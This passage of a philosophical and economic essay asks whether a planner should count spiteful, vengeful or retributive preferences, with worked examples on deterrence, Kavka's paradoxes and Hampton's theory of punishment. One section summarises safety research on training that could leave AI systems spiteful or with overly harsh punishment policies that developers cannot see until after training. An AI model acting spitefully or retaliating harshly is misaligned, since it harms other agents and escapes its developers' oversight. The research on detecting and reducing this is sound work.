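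The exception for feelings has an awkward result in cases of cruelty. The onlookers' pleasure counts again, so hurting the prisoner still gives the higher total, but a stranger's wish for the offender to suffer does not count if the stranger gets no pleasure from it. Ng allows that practical difficulties and bad side effects may give planners reason to disregard some external preferences even when they affect people's happiness, but the pleasure itself still counts as a gain.

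### Malicious pleasure as a good

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham wrote that the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain is, taken by itself, as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity. In his view, malice is bad because of the pain and other harm that come with it.

The philosopher J.J.C. Smart defended the same view in the twentieth century, and Harsanyi cites him as an opponent. Smart imagined a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted by the thought. Smart thought this universe better than one in which the being has the same false belief and is miserable. If so, the sadist's pleasure has some value when it harms nobody. Our disgust at it is easy to explain, since the sadists we know of do harm, and we learn to recoil from the pleasure as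 well as the injury.

Smart's example will not persuade people who find the deluded sadist's universe worse. Even someone who agrees with Smart could refuse to extend his view to the prisoner case. The deluded sadist's pleasure harms nobody, whereas in the prisoner case the pleasure serves as a reason for hurting someone. One can be glad that a person is happy and still deny that the happiness justifies the pain it requires. Harsanyi's goodwill argument concerns only the claim about justification.

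Amartya Sen compared two cases. In one, a government taxes a richer person to help a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for fun. If each person's utility is the same in both cases, which would require a ruinous tax, a planner who considers only utilities must rank the two cases as equally good. Sen thought this alone was a reason to consider where utility comes from.

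R.M. Hare, another utilitarian philosopher, replied that such examples are too fantastic to test a moral theory. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied, but said that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. Chang answers that the desire need not be strong if there are enough Nazis and few enough Jews. A planner also needs to know whether to count such preferences in much more ordinary cases, such as when xenophobic preferences might tip a close decision about immigration.

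Kaplow and Shavell give the most thorough modern case for counting all preferences. They defend welfarism, the view that the social objective should depend only on how well off each individual is, and they hold that anything people care about can affect that. They oppose using fairness as an independent principle for choosing legal rules. But if people have a taste for fairness or retribution, satisfying it makes them better off, so it counts like any other taste. A planner therefore has some reason to punish an offender if a stranger enjoys seeing the offender suffer, but the stranger's belief that the offender deserves it is not itself a reason.

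This treatment is consistent, since it would be odd to count a taste for opera and ignore a taste for justice that matters more to the person who has it. But it may misrepresent the stranger, who would say that the offender should suffer because of what he did, and would probably be embarrassed that the planner had recorded this as something the stranger enjoys.

Kaplow and Shavell also suggest that a sadist's gain will usually be smaller than everyone else's losses, and that policies opposed to a bad preference may change it over time. Chang thinks neither point is enough, because persecution would be wrong even if the majority's hatred could never change. Economists have also disagreed about whether such gains should count. George Stigler suggested in 1970 that an offender's gain from a crime is not a gain to society if society has branded it illicit, and Shavell himself suggested in 1987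 that the pleasure of battering someone might not enter social welfare.

Counting what people want for others in general has more support. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes a review by Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who argue that it makes little sense to work out the best policies as if people cared only about their own consumption, when many are altruistic or dislike inequality. But the paper also points out that some people may want to increase some inequalities. An economist who counts generous preferences needs a reason to exclude preferences like these.

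### A ban that spiteful people would accept

Armstrong's remark about game-theoretical reasons for removing anti-altruistic preferences points to a different kind of argument, which might persuade the spiteful themselves. Suppose that Ann and Bob each put a weight of −0.8 on the other's welfare, and that each can spend 1 unit of welfare to cost the other 1.5. If Ann does this, her utility changes by:

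−1 + (0.8 × 1.5) = +0.2

She gains 0.2 whatever Bob does, and he is in the same position. So both attack, and each loses 2.5 units of welfare, the 1 they spent and the 1.5 the other took. Each also enjoys the other's loss, but not enough to make up for their own:

−2.5 + (0.8 × 2.5) = −0.5

Both end up worse off by their own spiteful measure, so both would vote for a ban on such attacks without becoming any nicer.

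The argument fails when the ill will is one-sided. Suppose Bob puts no weight on Ann's welfare. He will never attack, since he would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. Without a ban, Ann attacks, gaining 0.2 while Bob loses 1.5. A ban would take away her 0.2 without protecting her from anything Bob would do, so she has no reason to agree to it unless someone compensates her.

Most of the troubling cases look like this one. The prisoner is no threat to the onlookers, and the man who committed the assault is no threat to a stranger reading about him in a distant city. One could reply that nobody knows in advance who will be hated, so everyone should want the protection. This might persuade a bigot who could imagine belonging to a persecuted minority, but it is less likely to persuade the stranger, who doesn't expect to assault anyone and may think he would deserve to suffer if he did.

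There is another gap, between banning spiteful acts and removing spite from the social objective. In the mutual case, a planner who adds up full utilities, spite included, already opposes the attacks, because they produce a total of −1. In fact, when two people put the same weight a on each other, the sum of their utilities is:

(1 + a) × (Ann's welfare + Bob's welfare)

At a = −0.8, this is a fifth of their total welfare, so it ranks every outcome exactly as total welfare does. Removing the spite would change none of the planner's decisions. Removing it matters only when a falls below −1, where the bracket turns negative. But at −1.2, each person gains 0.5 from the exchange of attacks, so neither wants a ban any longer.

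So when ill will is equal, the argument supports removing spite only where removal makes no difference. If one person hates more, removing spite changes the result, because the plain sum gives less weight to the more hated person's welfare. But the person who hates more then has less to gain from agreeing to remove it. This argument justifies rules against mutual harm but not much more, though Armstrong may well have had other game-theoretical reasons in mind.

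### When everyone prefers the worse outcome

At weights of −1.2, excluding spite has a cost of its own. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Bob both have a welfare of 10 with one in which both have nothing. Each one's utility in the good outcome is:

10 − (1.2 × 10) = −2

Suppose two people each have 10 in the good outcome and 0 in the bad one. Both prefer the bad outcome, because each minds the other's 10 more than they enjoy their own. A planner who leaves out the spite compares totals of 20 and 0 and chooses the good outcome. As in the example of the two neighbours and the storm, this breaks the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better.

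Few pairs of people hate each other this much. Levine's estimate for even the most spiteful group was −0.9. But much milder feelings can produce the same result in a large group. If 101 people each put a weight of −0.012 on each of the other hundred, each person's utility is again −2 when everybody has 10.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that this generalizes beyond the example. In Sen's two cases, everyone has the same utility under the tax as under the torture, but a social objective might rank the tax higher because of the motive behind the torture. If both people then get a small extra benefit in the torture case, such as a cup of coffee, they both prefer that case to the tax. Unless so small a benefit reverses the social ranking, the objective still puts the tax first, against the wishes of both. The same argument applies to any objective that ranks one outcome above another when each person's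 utility is the same in both. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should reject all such objectives.

Sen had found a related conflict in 1970 and drawn the opposite conclusion. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, one prudish and one lewd. The prude would rather not read it, and the lewd man would like to. If only their preferences about their own reading count, the lewd man should have the book. But the prude would rather read it himself than have the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would give up reading it to have the prude shocked. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes be set aside, since following it here means that meddlesome preferences override each person's say over his own reading.

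The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. If the two men want to make a bargain, a liberal seems to have little reason to stop them. Chang extends this idea to external preferences in general. The planner ignores them whenever people disagree, but follows a preference that everyone shares, whatever its source. The planner therefore never makes everyone worse off by their own lights, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument fails because Chang allows the ranking to be discontinuous.

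With weights of −1.01, Ann and Bob both prefer having nothing, so Chang's planner chooses that outcome. If Bob's weight rises to −0.99, he slightly prefers that they get 10 each. The two no longer agree, and the planner gives them 10 each. This jump can look arbitrary, because a tiny change in Bob's feelings makes a large difference to welfare. But the objection may not be very damaging, since consent often works this way. Whether taking someone's watch is a gift or a theft can also depend on a small difference in how the owner feels.

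A planner could instead apply the Pareto principle only to the preferences that remain after laundering. This removes the conflict by definition, but the principle then loses much of its appeal, which came from the idea that nobody should overrule what everyone actually wants.

A theorem in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) starts from a modest-looking reason for giving up the Pareto principle, which is that when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must follow that person's preference. This requirement is meant to block paternalism about matters such as retirement saving or gambling. If only Ann's outcome is in question, her feelings about other people can't affect her choice, since nothing changes for them, so society follows her preferences about her own life. The same holds for Bob. By much the same reasoning as with Harsanyi's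 coin tosses, the social objective must then be a weighted sum of what each person wants for themselves, and other-regarding preferences can affect only the weights.

The proof assumes that people don't care how their own outcomes relate to other people's. This rules out envy and the dislike of being behind, but allows constant spite like Ann's. Mori contrasts the theorem with a result by Eden and Piacquadio (2026), who keep the Pareto principle and find that, in their model, what people want for others then almost entirely determines the social objective. Together, the two results leave less room for compromise between excluding such preferences and counting them than one might have hoped.

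Mori also suggests taking the weights from people's concern for one another. The ratio of society's weights on any two people would be the geometric mean of the ratios that each member of society gives them. Suppose the victim and the stranger each give the offender a tenth of the weight they give the victim, while the offender gives himself ten times the victim's weight. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or about 0.46, so the offender counts for less than half as much as the victim. Dworkin's complaint would apply again, since the offender's fate depends on what others think of him. The method also requires everyone to give everyone else some positive weight, so it cannot represent outright spite.

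### Letting people judge each other's preferences

In all these proposals, the planner or a philosopher advising the planner decides which preferences to correct. Segal and Zhou (2026) start *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* from the fact that citizens themselves disagree about this. Some citizens think certain preferences are wrong, because those preferences harm others or are morally unacceptable, and don't want them included in the sum. These citizens may still be willing to compromise with people who also think such preferences are wrong but believe society should accept them.

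Society could correct people's preferences in two ways. In the first, each citizen corrects everybody's preferences as that citizen thinks right and combines the results into an overall view. Society then combines these views. In the second, society combines everyone's opinions of what Ann's corrected preferences should be, does the same for Bob and everyone else, and then combines the corrected preferences.

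With simple addition, it makes no difference whether society combines the judges' opinions or the people's utilities first, just as a grid has the same total whether one adds by row or by column. With other rules, the order can matter. Suppose a society averages the opinions of different judges but multiplies the utilities of different people. One judge assigns two people corrected utilities of 1 and 4, and another assigns them 3 and 2. If each judge multiplies first, the results are 4 and 6, which average 5. If society averages the judges' opinions first, the two people get 2 and 3, which multiply to 6. A rival policy that everyone agrees is worth 5.5 would therefore be chosen if the judges multiply first, but not if society averages first.

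Segal and Zhou prove that if the two methods yield the same social ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities. The rule could still give extra weight to people who are badly off, because it doesn't have to add the utilities themselves.

The result supports adding up preferences after laundering them, but it lets the citizens decide how to launder them. If half the citizens would reduce the stranger's wish to zero and half would leave it alone, simple averaging would give it half its original weight. As with the onlookers, a large enough number of people with the same wish would offset that reduction.

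### The four people again

Applied to the assault, the proposals divide the four people in different places.

| | Neighbour | Victim | Stranger | Sadist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi in 1977 | Counts | Excluded if the wish is resentment | Counts unless it is ill will | Excluded |
| Dworkin | Counts | Counts only if an answer is a good for the victim | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ng | Counts | Felt relief counts | Felt satisfaction counts | Pleasure counts |
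| Kaplow and Shavell | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Mori | Counts | Counts only if an answer is part of the victim's own outcome | Excluded | Excluded |

Every rule counts the neighbour's wish for a safer street, because that would benefit the neighbour. If the neighbour also wants other people to be safe, Dworkin's and Ng's rules ignore that part of the wish, but the omission matters little because the sum already includes those people's own safety.

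Read strictly, Harsanyi's 1977 rule might exclude a victim's wish to see the attacker punished but count a stranger's. The victim's anger is close to resentment, which the rule excludes, while the stranger may feel little towards the offender and want him punished on principle. Harsanyi's later rule, which drops all external preferences, avoids this strange result by excluding the stranger's preference, as Dworkin does.

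Mori's requirement favours the offender most. If a sentence would deter nobody and make no difference to the victim's own life, only the offender's outcome is at stake, so society must follow his preference, which is presumably to go free.

None of the five rules by itself produces Armstrong's division, which counts the neighbour's and the victim's preferences but not the stranger's. Dworkin's and Mori's come closest, but they produce it only if punishing the wrong benefits the victim, as a safer street benefits the neighbour. The stranger might reply that living in a society that punishes wrongs benefits the stranger too. To count the victim's preference but not the stranger's, a planner would have to explain what claim the assault gave the victim that nobody else can share.

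## Wanting punishment for its effects

All five rules count the neighbour's wish for a safer street. The neighbour wants the offender to suffer only because it would make the street safer, so a planner can count the safety as a benefit and the suffering as a harm. If better street lighting would prevent as many assaults as a prison sentence, the planner can install the lights and drop the sentence, and the neighbour still gets everything they wanted.

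When nothing gentler works as well, the planner has to decide how much punishment to threaten.

### How large the threat has to be

Suppose that a theft is worth 100 to the thief and that the courts punish one theft in four. A thief who weighs up the odds will hold back only if the expected punishment is greater than the gain:

1/4 × punishment > 100

The punishment must therefore be above 400. If the courts also take back the stolen goods whenever they convict, the thief keeps the 100 only three times in four, and a punishment above 300 is enough. Taking back the goods would not by itself deter this thief, because stealing would still bring in 75 on average.

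Jeremy Bentham set out the principles behind this sum in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A punishment has to outweigh what the offender gains from the offence, and it has to be larger if it is uncertain or delayed. It should also give an offender a reason to stop partway, which he lacks if ten blows bring the same sentence as five. Subject to those requirements, the punishment should be as small as possible.

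Some of Bentham's contemporaries objected that people in the grip of passion do not calculate. He replied that everyone does, some less exactly than others, and that even most madmen are afraid of the strait waistcoat. He may be right, but people calculate with the odds they believe in. A thief who thinks the courts punish only one theft in ten would be deterred only by a threat above 1,000.

The planner could also try to make punishment more likely. If the courts punished half of all thefts, a threat just above 200 would be enough. This would not reduce the total suffering of the thieves who steal regardless, since twice as many of them would each suffer half as much, but it would spread the suffering more evenly.

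### Real and apparent punishment

Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment*, drafted in the 1770s, treated the pain of punishment as a harm that a legislator imposes in the hope of reducing crime. The offender is as much a member of the community as the victim, so the legislator has just as much reason to consider the offender's interests. Sverdlik (2025), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780*, points out that Bentham used the same basic assumptions to decide which acts should be crimes.

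If a punishment of 410 deters thieves as well as one of 1,000, the other 590 is what Bentham called "misery run to waste". The neighbour should not object to sparing the thief that 590, but the stranger might if they think the thief deserves the full 1,000.

Would-be offenders respond to what they expect to happen to them, so only the appearance of punishment deters them. Bentham concluded in *The Rationale of Punishment* that the real punishment should be as small as possible and the apparent punishment as great as possible. He argued that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging the man himself, it would be foolish or cruel to hang the man. He also imagined a country that always punishes its offenders but where nobody else ever hears of it. The offenders would suffer as much as ever, and the punishment would do almost no good.

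We can combine these two cases into a test of motives. Suppose each of the four people who want the man punished for the assault can choose between a fake sentence that the public believes is real and a real one that the public never hears about. The neighbour should choose the fake one, while the stranger and the sadist should choose the real one. A victim who wants the man to answer for what he did would probably choose the real one too, though a victim who mainly wants other people to acknowledge the wrong might hesitate.

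A real government would find it hard to rely on fake sentences, because the offender would know the sentence was a sham and would have less to fear next time. Bentham himself thought some real punishment might be necessary to reform offenders or compensate the people they had injured.

### Punishing an innocent man

A planner should refuse some wishes even when they are purely instrumental. In an example the philosopher E.F. Carritt gave in 1947, a very cruel crime has become common and the police can't catch any of the criminals. The authorities could frame an innocent man so convincingly that everyone thinks him guilty, and then hang him as a warning.

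Someone can want this hanging without bearing the man any ill will. They might like him, and would be glad to hear of a gentler way to stop the crimes. A planner who excluded only anti-altruistic preferences would therefore still count this wish. The man's death would count as a loss, but enough frightened people could outweigh it, just as enough onlookers could outweigh the prisoner's pain.

Carritt meant the example as an objection to utilitarianism. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, replied by asking who would have the authority to do this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", under which senior judges, in consultation with the chief of police and others, may arrange the conviction of an innocent man during a crime wave if they think it would be best for society. Nobody could easily check what these officials were doing. Citizens would not know whether a convict was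 guilty or whether to feel sorry for him, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Punishment deters crime much as a price deters a purchase, and Rawls compared a system that punished the innocent to a shop whose prices change at random. A utilitarian legislator would therefore be very unlikely to set up telishment.

Rawls argued that legislators and judges justify punishment differently. A legislator can justify putting people in jail at all by its effects, but a judge can justify sending a particular man to jail only on the ground that he broke the law. The law as a whole can therefore exist to deter crime, even though no judge may punish someone merely to deter others.

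This is a good argument against a standing practice of framing people. It is less convincing against a single official who could frame one man and be sure nobody would find out. Rawls could say that no institution worth having would give the official that authority, but an official who cares only about results might not see why that matters. Many retributivists would instead add a right that no gain to society can override. Either remedy requires the planner to restrict the means as well as exclude malice.

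Rawls's argument also applies to Bentham's effigy. If a government regularly faked its punishments, people would eventually doubt all of them, and the government would have to actually punish someone to be believed.

### After the crime

So far the planner has only had to decide what punishment to threaten. Once someone has committed the crime anyway, carrying out the threat may do no good.

Suppose a bicycle is worth 300 to its owner and 100 to a thief. If the thief takes it and sells it, the owner can sue him. Suing would leave the owner 150 worse off, in time and trouble, and the thief 400 worse off, but it would not bring back the bicycle. An owner who cares only about their own welfare will therefore not sue. If the thief can foresee this, the owner's threats will not deter him, and he will take the bicycle.

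Now suppose that the owner puts a weight of −0.5 on the welfare of anyone who steals from them. Going to court changes this owner's utility by:

−150 + (0.5 × 400) = +50

This owner will go to court. A thief who knows this leaves the bicycle alone, so the owner keeps it without having to sue. Any weight below −0.375 would have the same effect. But if the thief steals the bicycle anyway, the vengeful owner loses 450 in welfare, while an indifferent owner would lose only 300.

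Game theorists normally regard a threat as credible only if the person making it would have an interest in carrying it out. *Credible Threats* (2025) explains how anger and frustration could make other threats credible. It contrasts this explanation with Thomas Schelling's work on deterrence in the 1950s, which took for granted that people could commit themselves or that others would believe them.

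The economist Robert Frank had developed a similar idea in the 1980s. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) presents a model in which people acquire tastes because those tastes commit them to actions that will later look unattractive. Someone who blushes when lying may be embarrassed, but benefits from being known as a blusher when others need someone they can trust. Frank's later book *Passions Within Reason* extends this to anger. According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so would not benefit them.

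Anger protects people only if others can predict it. A thief who can't tell vengeful owners from forgiving ones will treat them alike, so a vengeful owner is no safer than a forgiving one. Anger can also make things much worse once deterrence has failed. According to Prospect, Frank began his book with the Hatfields' massacre of some of the McCoys, an unnecessary act of revenge that provoked revenge against the Hatfields.

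Many threats to punish are credible without any ill will. An owner who has several other bicycles may sue the first thief to discourage others. Vengefulness adds credibility only when the future benefit of punishing would not justify the effort and expense, for example because no one else will hear about the punishment.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't bluff, because spies would probably find out. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the enemy will almost certainly not attack. But if the enemy did attack, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so it would be wrong.

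Kavka argued that it may be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. The intention itself can prevent the attack without anyone being hurt. He assumed only that when a catastrophe is at stake, people should do whatever is most useful, provided this carries little risk of their doing something evil.

Kavka's next paradox is that rational, good people can't form the intention to retaliate. They already know that they would have conclusive reasons not to do it, and promising themselves that they will doesn't change those reasons. A vengeful person can form the intention easily. So it may be right to form the intention, even though only a worse person could do so.

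It may therefore be right for good people to corrupt themselves. They might do this through a programme of re-education, much as a lazy student enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka's most relevant conclusion here is that it may be wrong for people who are already vengeful to reform.

Someone could make the same complaint about a planner who removes vengeful preferences, but the argument covers very few cases. It requires an enormous threatened harm and an enemy who would see through a bluff, and Kavka thought such situations would be rare. Punishing the man who committed the assault would also differ from retaliating against a nation, because it would fall on the guilty person.

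David Lewis compared several responses to the paradox in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). Anthony Kenny thought it wrong even to form the intention to retaliate. David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to carry it out. Lewis agreed with Kavka that forming the intention could be right and carrying it out wrong, and saw no contradiction because these are two different acts. Similarly, a planner can think it useful that people are disposed to take revenge, but not count the revenge as a benefit when they take it.

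Lewis still had some sympathy for vengefulness. He doubted that a man could love his country without any inclination to harm its enemies, and he thought it artificial to despise the vengefulness while treasuring the loyalty. This is a reason to be cautious about trying to rid people of the wish for revenge. It is a weaker reason to count that wish in the social objective, because a planner can value someone's loyalty to a friend without valuing the suffering of the friend's enemies.

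### How much altruism is too much

Vengefulness might also help deterrence in more ordinary cases. In *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, Povey (2020) asks whether people who cared more about each other would always treat each other better.

On Povey's imaginary island, people sit in adjoining gardens drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and each must either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into someone else's garden. A bottle lowers the recipient's welfare by 1, and walking to the bin lowers the walker's by somewhere between 0 and 1, so throwing harms the recipient more than it spares the thrower. The islanders all put the same weight on other people's welfare, somewhere between 0 (purely selfish) and 1 (perfectly altruistic). They threaten that if anyone throws a bottle, everyone who finishes later will throw theirs into that person's garden.

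More altruistic islanders are less tempted to throw the first bottle. But they are also less willing to punish, because they mind hurting the offender. Punishment also hurts them less when they offend, because they take some comfort in the walks it saves the punishers.

Suppose that people value each turn at 45 percent of the turn before, and that walks of every length are equally likely. Povey's formulas then give these results:

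| Weight on others | Most that anyone gains by throwing | Worst punishment others will carry out | Can the threat keep the island clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | No |
| 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | No |

Selfish islanders punish at every opportunity, but the temptation to litter is still too great for punishment to deter them. At a weight of 0.9, islanders are rarely tempted unless the bin is very far away, but they are so reluctant to punish that they can't deter littering even then.

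Povey proves that however patient people are, the threat fails for a range of weights just below 1. At exactly 1 the problem disappears, since a perfect altruist would always walk to the bin. The weight that keeps the island clean for the widest range of patience is always strictly between 0 and 1, and with these evenly spread walks it is about 0.42.

The model supports a limit on altruism, but it does not support malice. Povey excludes negative weights, so none of the islanders wants anyone to suffer for its own sake. When punishing would hurt them more than it helps, they still do it because the others will punish them if they refuse. Deterrence therefore does not require an intrinsic wish to punish, at least on an island where everyone can see what everyone else does.

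The result is still a warning to a planner who excludes all ill will and then adds up everyone's welfare equally. Like Povey's perfect altruist, this planner puts a weight of 1 on other people's welfare, but the people being governed do not. They are still tempted to commit crimes. A planner who decides case by case will punish a crime only if the punishment does enough good from then on, and people who expect to be let off have less reason to obey the law.

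### Whether the law can replace the wish

One reply is that the planner should set punishments in advance rather than case by case. Under Rawls's division of labour, a legislature can fix the punishment for theft at 410, and judges can then apply the law without asking whether it will do any good this time. As Rawls put it, an institution chosen for its effects becomes retributive in how it treats particular cases, though the judges need not hate anyone.

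If everyone expects the courts to follow the law, letting one thief off would lead others to doubt that they will. Punishing him therefore protects the law's credibility, even if he would never steal again. Lewis likewise noted that people can give themselves a reason to carry out a threat by staking their reputation on it in advance.

However, courts depend on people being willing to take part. The bicycle's owner may still decide that pursuing the thief isn't worth 150. Akerlof (2015), in *Anger and Enforcement*, argues that observers who get angry when someone breaks a rule and punish the violator often play a critical part in enforcing it. In his model, they excuse a violation if a reasonable person in similar circumstances would also have broken the rule. A government could replace some of this anger by paying the owner's 150 or by fining witnesses who refuse to come forward. Neither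 is free, and a fine can more easily get a witness to turn up than to be helpful.

But the planner can leave this anger out of the social objective without removing it from people. If the planner doesn't count the stranger's wish to see thieves suffer, the stranger may still be just as angry and just as ready to testify. Deterrence would weaken if the planner also tried to make people less vengeful, or took over enforcement and decided each case on its merits.

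Adding the strangers' wish to the sum would not help the planner set punishments well either. Deterring the thief takes just over 400 whether or not the case reaches the newspapers. The strangers' total depends on how many of them hear about the case, so counting it could lead the planner to punish far too much in a notorious case and not at all in an obscure one.

The law helps least where there is no court, as in Kavka's nuclear case. Kavka mentions that the nation could hand the decision to someone known to be eager to retaliate, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A machine provides the commitment without any hatred, but then nobody can call off a pointless retaliation.

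### Deterrence and vengefulness in AI systems

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk face the same difficulty, since they want AI systems that can deter without being vengeful. A developer who sees one AI system punish another can't tell from the punishment alone whether the punisher is being vengeful or correctly trying to deter.

They suggest that training could produce spite for much the same reason Frank gives for anger. Other agents may give in to an AI system's demands if they believe it will accept large losses in a conflict, so training may favour systems that really are willing to accept those losses. As with Frank's blusher, this works best when others can observe what the system wants.

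Making an AI system less spiteful could therefore backfire, because its rivals might offer it worse deals. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know enough about how developers shaped the system's preferences, or may already have committed to a course of action. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

They think it fairly clear that an AI system should punish to deter, and never because it wants to harm the offender. But it is hard to make the threat credible with that motive alone. They mention an "updateless" punishment policy as one option. Roughly, the system does what it would have been best to commit to in advance, even if punishing no longer does any good. This resembles Gauthier's view that it is rational to carry out a threat if it was rational to make the threat. Such a system could deter others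 without hating anyone, but the three warn that it may be difficult to train.

Training could also leave the punishments far too harsh. Suppose several AI systems learn to cooperate because each will punish any defection forever. If the threat works, no system defects during training, so none carries out the punishment and training does nothing to make it milder. The developers might not discover how severe it is until some other agent defects after training.

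## Retribution owed to a victim

Unlike the neighbour, the victim of the assault would want the offender punished even if the punishment deterred nobody. A planner might still count this wish because it resembles the wish for a retraction. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that Ann is a thief, and she wants the editor to print a correction. The correction will embarrass the editor, but her wish is hardly malicious or meddlesome, because it concerns how people regard her.

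Some philosophers think that a crime damages the victim's standing and that punishing the offender repairs it. If they are right, the victim's wish for punishment is what Dworkin called a personal preference, like a neighbour's wish for a safer street. A stranger who wants the offender punished could not make the same claim, because the offender did not damage the stranger's standing.

### Hampton on wrongs and worth

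The American philosopher Jean Hampton developed this idea in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), a book she wrote with Jeffrie Murphy, and in an article of 1992. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All people have equal worth, and nothing anyone does can change that.
2. Someone who wrongs another person acts as if the victim were worth less than he is.
3. The victim's worth stays the same, but the act gives everyone, including the victim, apparent evidence that it is low.
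4. If nobody responds, other people seem to accept that one may treat the victim like this.
5. Punishment defeats the offender at the hands of the victim, or of a state acting for the victim, and so denies that he was ever above them.

An offender can treat a victim as someone whose objections don't matter without holding any opinion about the victim. A mugger who thinks only of the money still treats its owner this way by taking it by force.

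It is less clear that people take a failure to punish as agreement with the offender. When the police never catch a mugger, hardly anyone concludes that it was acceptable to rob the victim. Hampton's argument is more convincing when the authorities know who did it and choose to do nothing.

Hampton also distinguished the victim's wish from malice. A malicious victim wants to push the offender down to stand above him. Hampton thought this was self-defeating, because there is little glory in triumphing over someone just shown to be worthless. A victim who wants vindication only needs the offender brought down to the level everyone shares.

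### Condemnation and resentment

Hampton's theory builds on the older idea that punishment, unlike other penalties, expresses condemnation. A parking fine can cost more than a minor criminal sentence, but it doesn't condemn anyone. *Punishment as Language* quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of punishment as a conventional device for expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. Feinberg distinguished this condemnation from the "hard treatment" that conveys it, such as prison, though in practice the two go together.

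One of Feinberg's examples was Texas law, which had once treated a husband's killing of his wife's lover as justified. Feinberg thought people could demand punishment in such cases because they wanted the state to go on record that the killing was wrong, without wishing to see the husband suffer.

This supports the stranger's case as well as the victim's. If a state condemns crimes in the name of all its citizens, every citizen has some interest in what it condemns. A Texan who had never met the dead man could reasonably object to living under a law that treated the man's life as forfeit.

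In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill says the sentiment of justice has two ingredients, a desire to punish someone who has done harm and a belief that the harm fell on some definite person. He thought the desire grows out of self-defence and sympathy. Animals also retaliate for injuries to themselves and their young, but human beings can sympathise with anyone, and can see that a threat to others may also threaten them.

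Mill thought the desire to punish becomes moral only when people restrict it to harms that society has a common interest in preventing. Just people resent such harms even when someone else suffers them, and they don't resent other harms to themselves, however painful.

Although Mill insisted on a definite victim, he gives a planner little support for counting the victim's wish to punish but not a stranger's. In his view, sympathy makes the stranger feel much what the victim feels, and the victim's resentment is respectable only if the victim would also feel it on a stranger's behalf.

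### Nozick on revenge and retribution

Robert Nozick contrasted revenge with retribution in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). The assault victim does not fit neatly into either category, as the last column shows.

| | Revenge | Retribution | The victim's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | Any injury or slight | A wrong | A wrong |
| How far it can go | No built-in limit | As far as the wrong warrants | As far as the wrong warrants, if the aim is vindication |
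| Who can want it | Someone with a personal tie | Anyone | The person wronged |
| What gives pleasure | The suffering | Justice, if anything | Possibly either |
| Whether it commits one to treating like cases alike | No | Yes | Yes, if other victims have the same claim |

*Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment* rejects Nozick's claim that revenge by definition involves pleasure in another's suffering. Someone might avenge a brother out of duty and take no pleasure in it. If so, a planner can't conclude that a wish is for justice rather than revenge just because the person would take no pleasure in the punishment.

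Nozick also gave a formula for how much punishment an offender deserves:

Deserved punishment = responsibility × seriousness of the wrong

One formula for deserved punishment multiplies the seriousness of the wrong by the offender's responsibility, which runs from 0 to 1. If an assault has a seriousness of 40 and a mental disorder leaves the attacker only half responsible, he deserves a punishment of 20. Nobody can measure seriousness this exactly, but the formula sets a limit that doesn't depend on how angry the victim is.

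For Nozick, punishment is also a message to the offender about how wrong his act was. *Nozick's Revenge* (2009) observes that he was unusual among retributivists in thinking that it matters how the offender understands the penalty. Most retributivists also try to separate retribution from vengeance, whereas Nozick took the similarity between them seriously.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, however, he wrote that offenders owe their victims compensation, not this punishment. In his view, the victim may care more than anyone about the punishment but has no special authority over it. A planner who wants to treat punishment as owed to the victim therefore needs something like Hampton's argument.

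### If the claim belongs to the victim

If Hampton is right, the claim resembles a debt because only the offender owes it, the victim can cancel it, and its size depends on the wrong done.

If the victim tells the court that they forgive the man and want no punishment, the planner should count nothing on their behalf. The neighbour's interest in safety remains, so the court may still have a reason to jail the man, but it could no longer claim to be doing so for the victim.

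Forgiving an offender is different from waiving a claim against him. Murphy, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, understood forgiveness as overcoming resentment, which a victim can do while still thinking that the offender should serve his sentence. Another victim might waive the claim out of exhaustion but still hate the offender. The planner therefore has to ask what victims want done as well as how they feel.

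Waivers can also be unreliable. A woman whose husband beats her may ask the police to let him go because she is afraid of him. Worse, she may have come to believe that she deserves no better. Murphy warned that forgiving too readily can show a lack of self-respect, and on Hampton's theory such a waiver would be a sign of how much damage the wrong had done. A planner might accept a waiver only from someone who is safe and who thinks they had a claim. That seems sensible, though it reduces the victim's authority over the claim.

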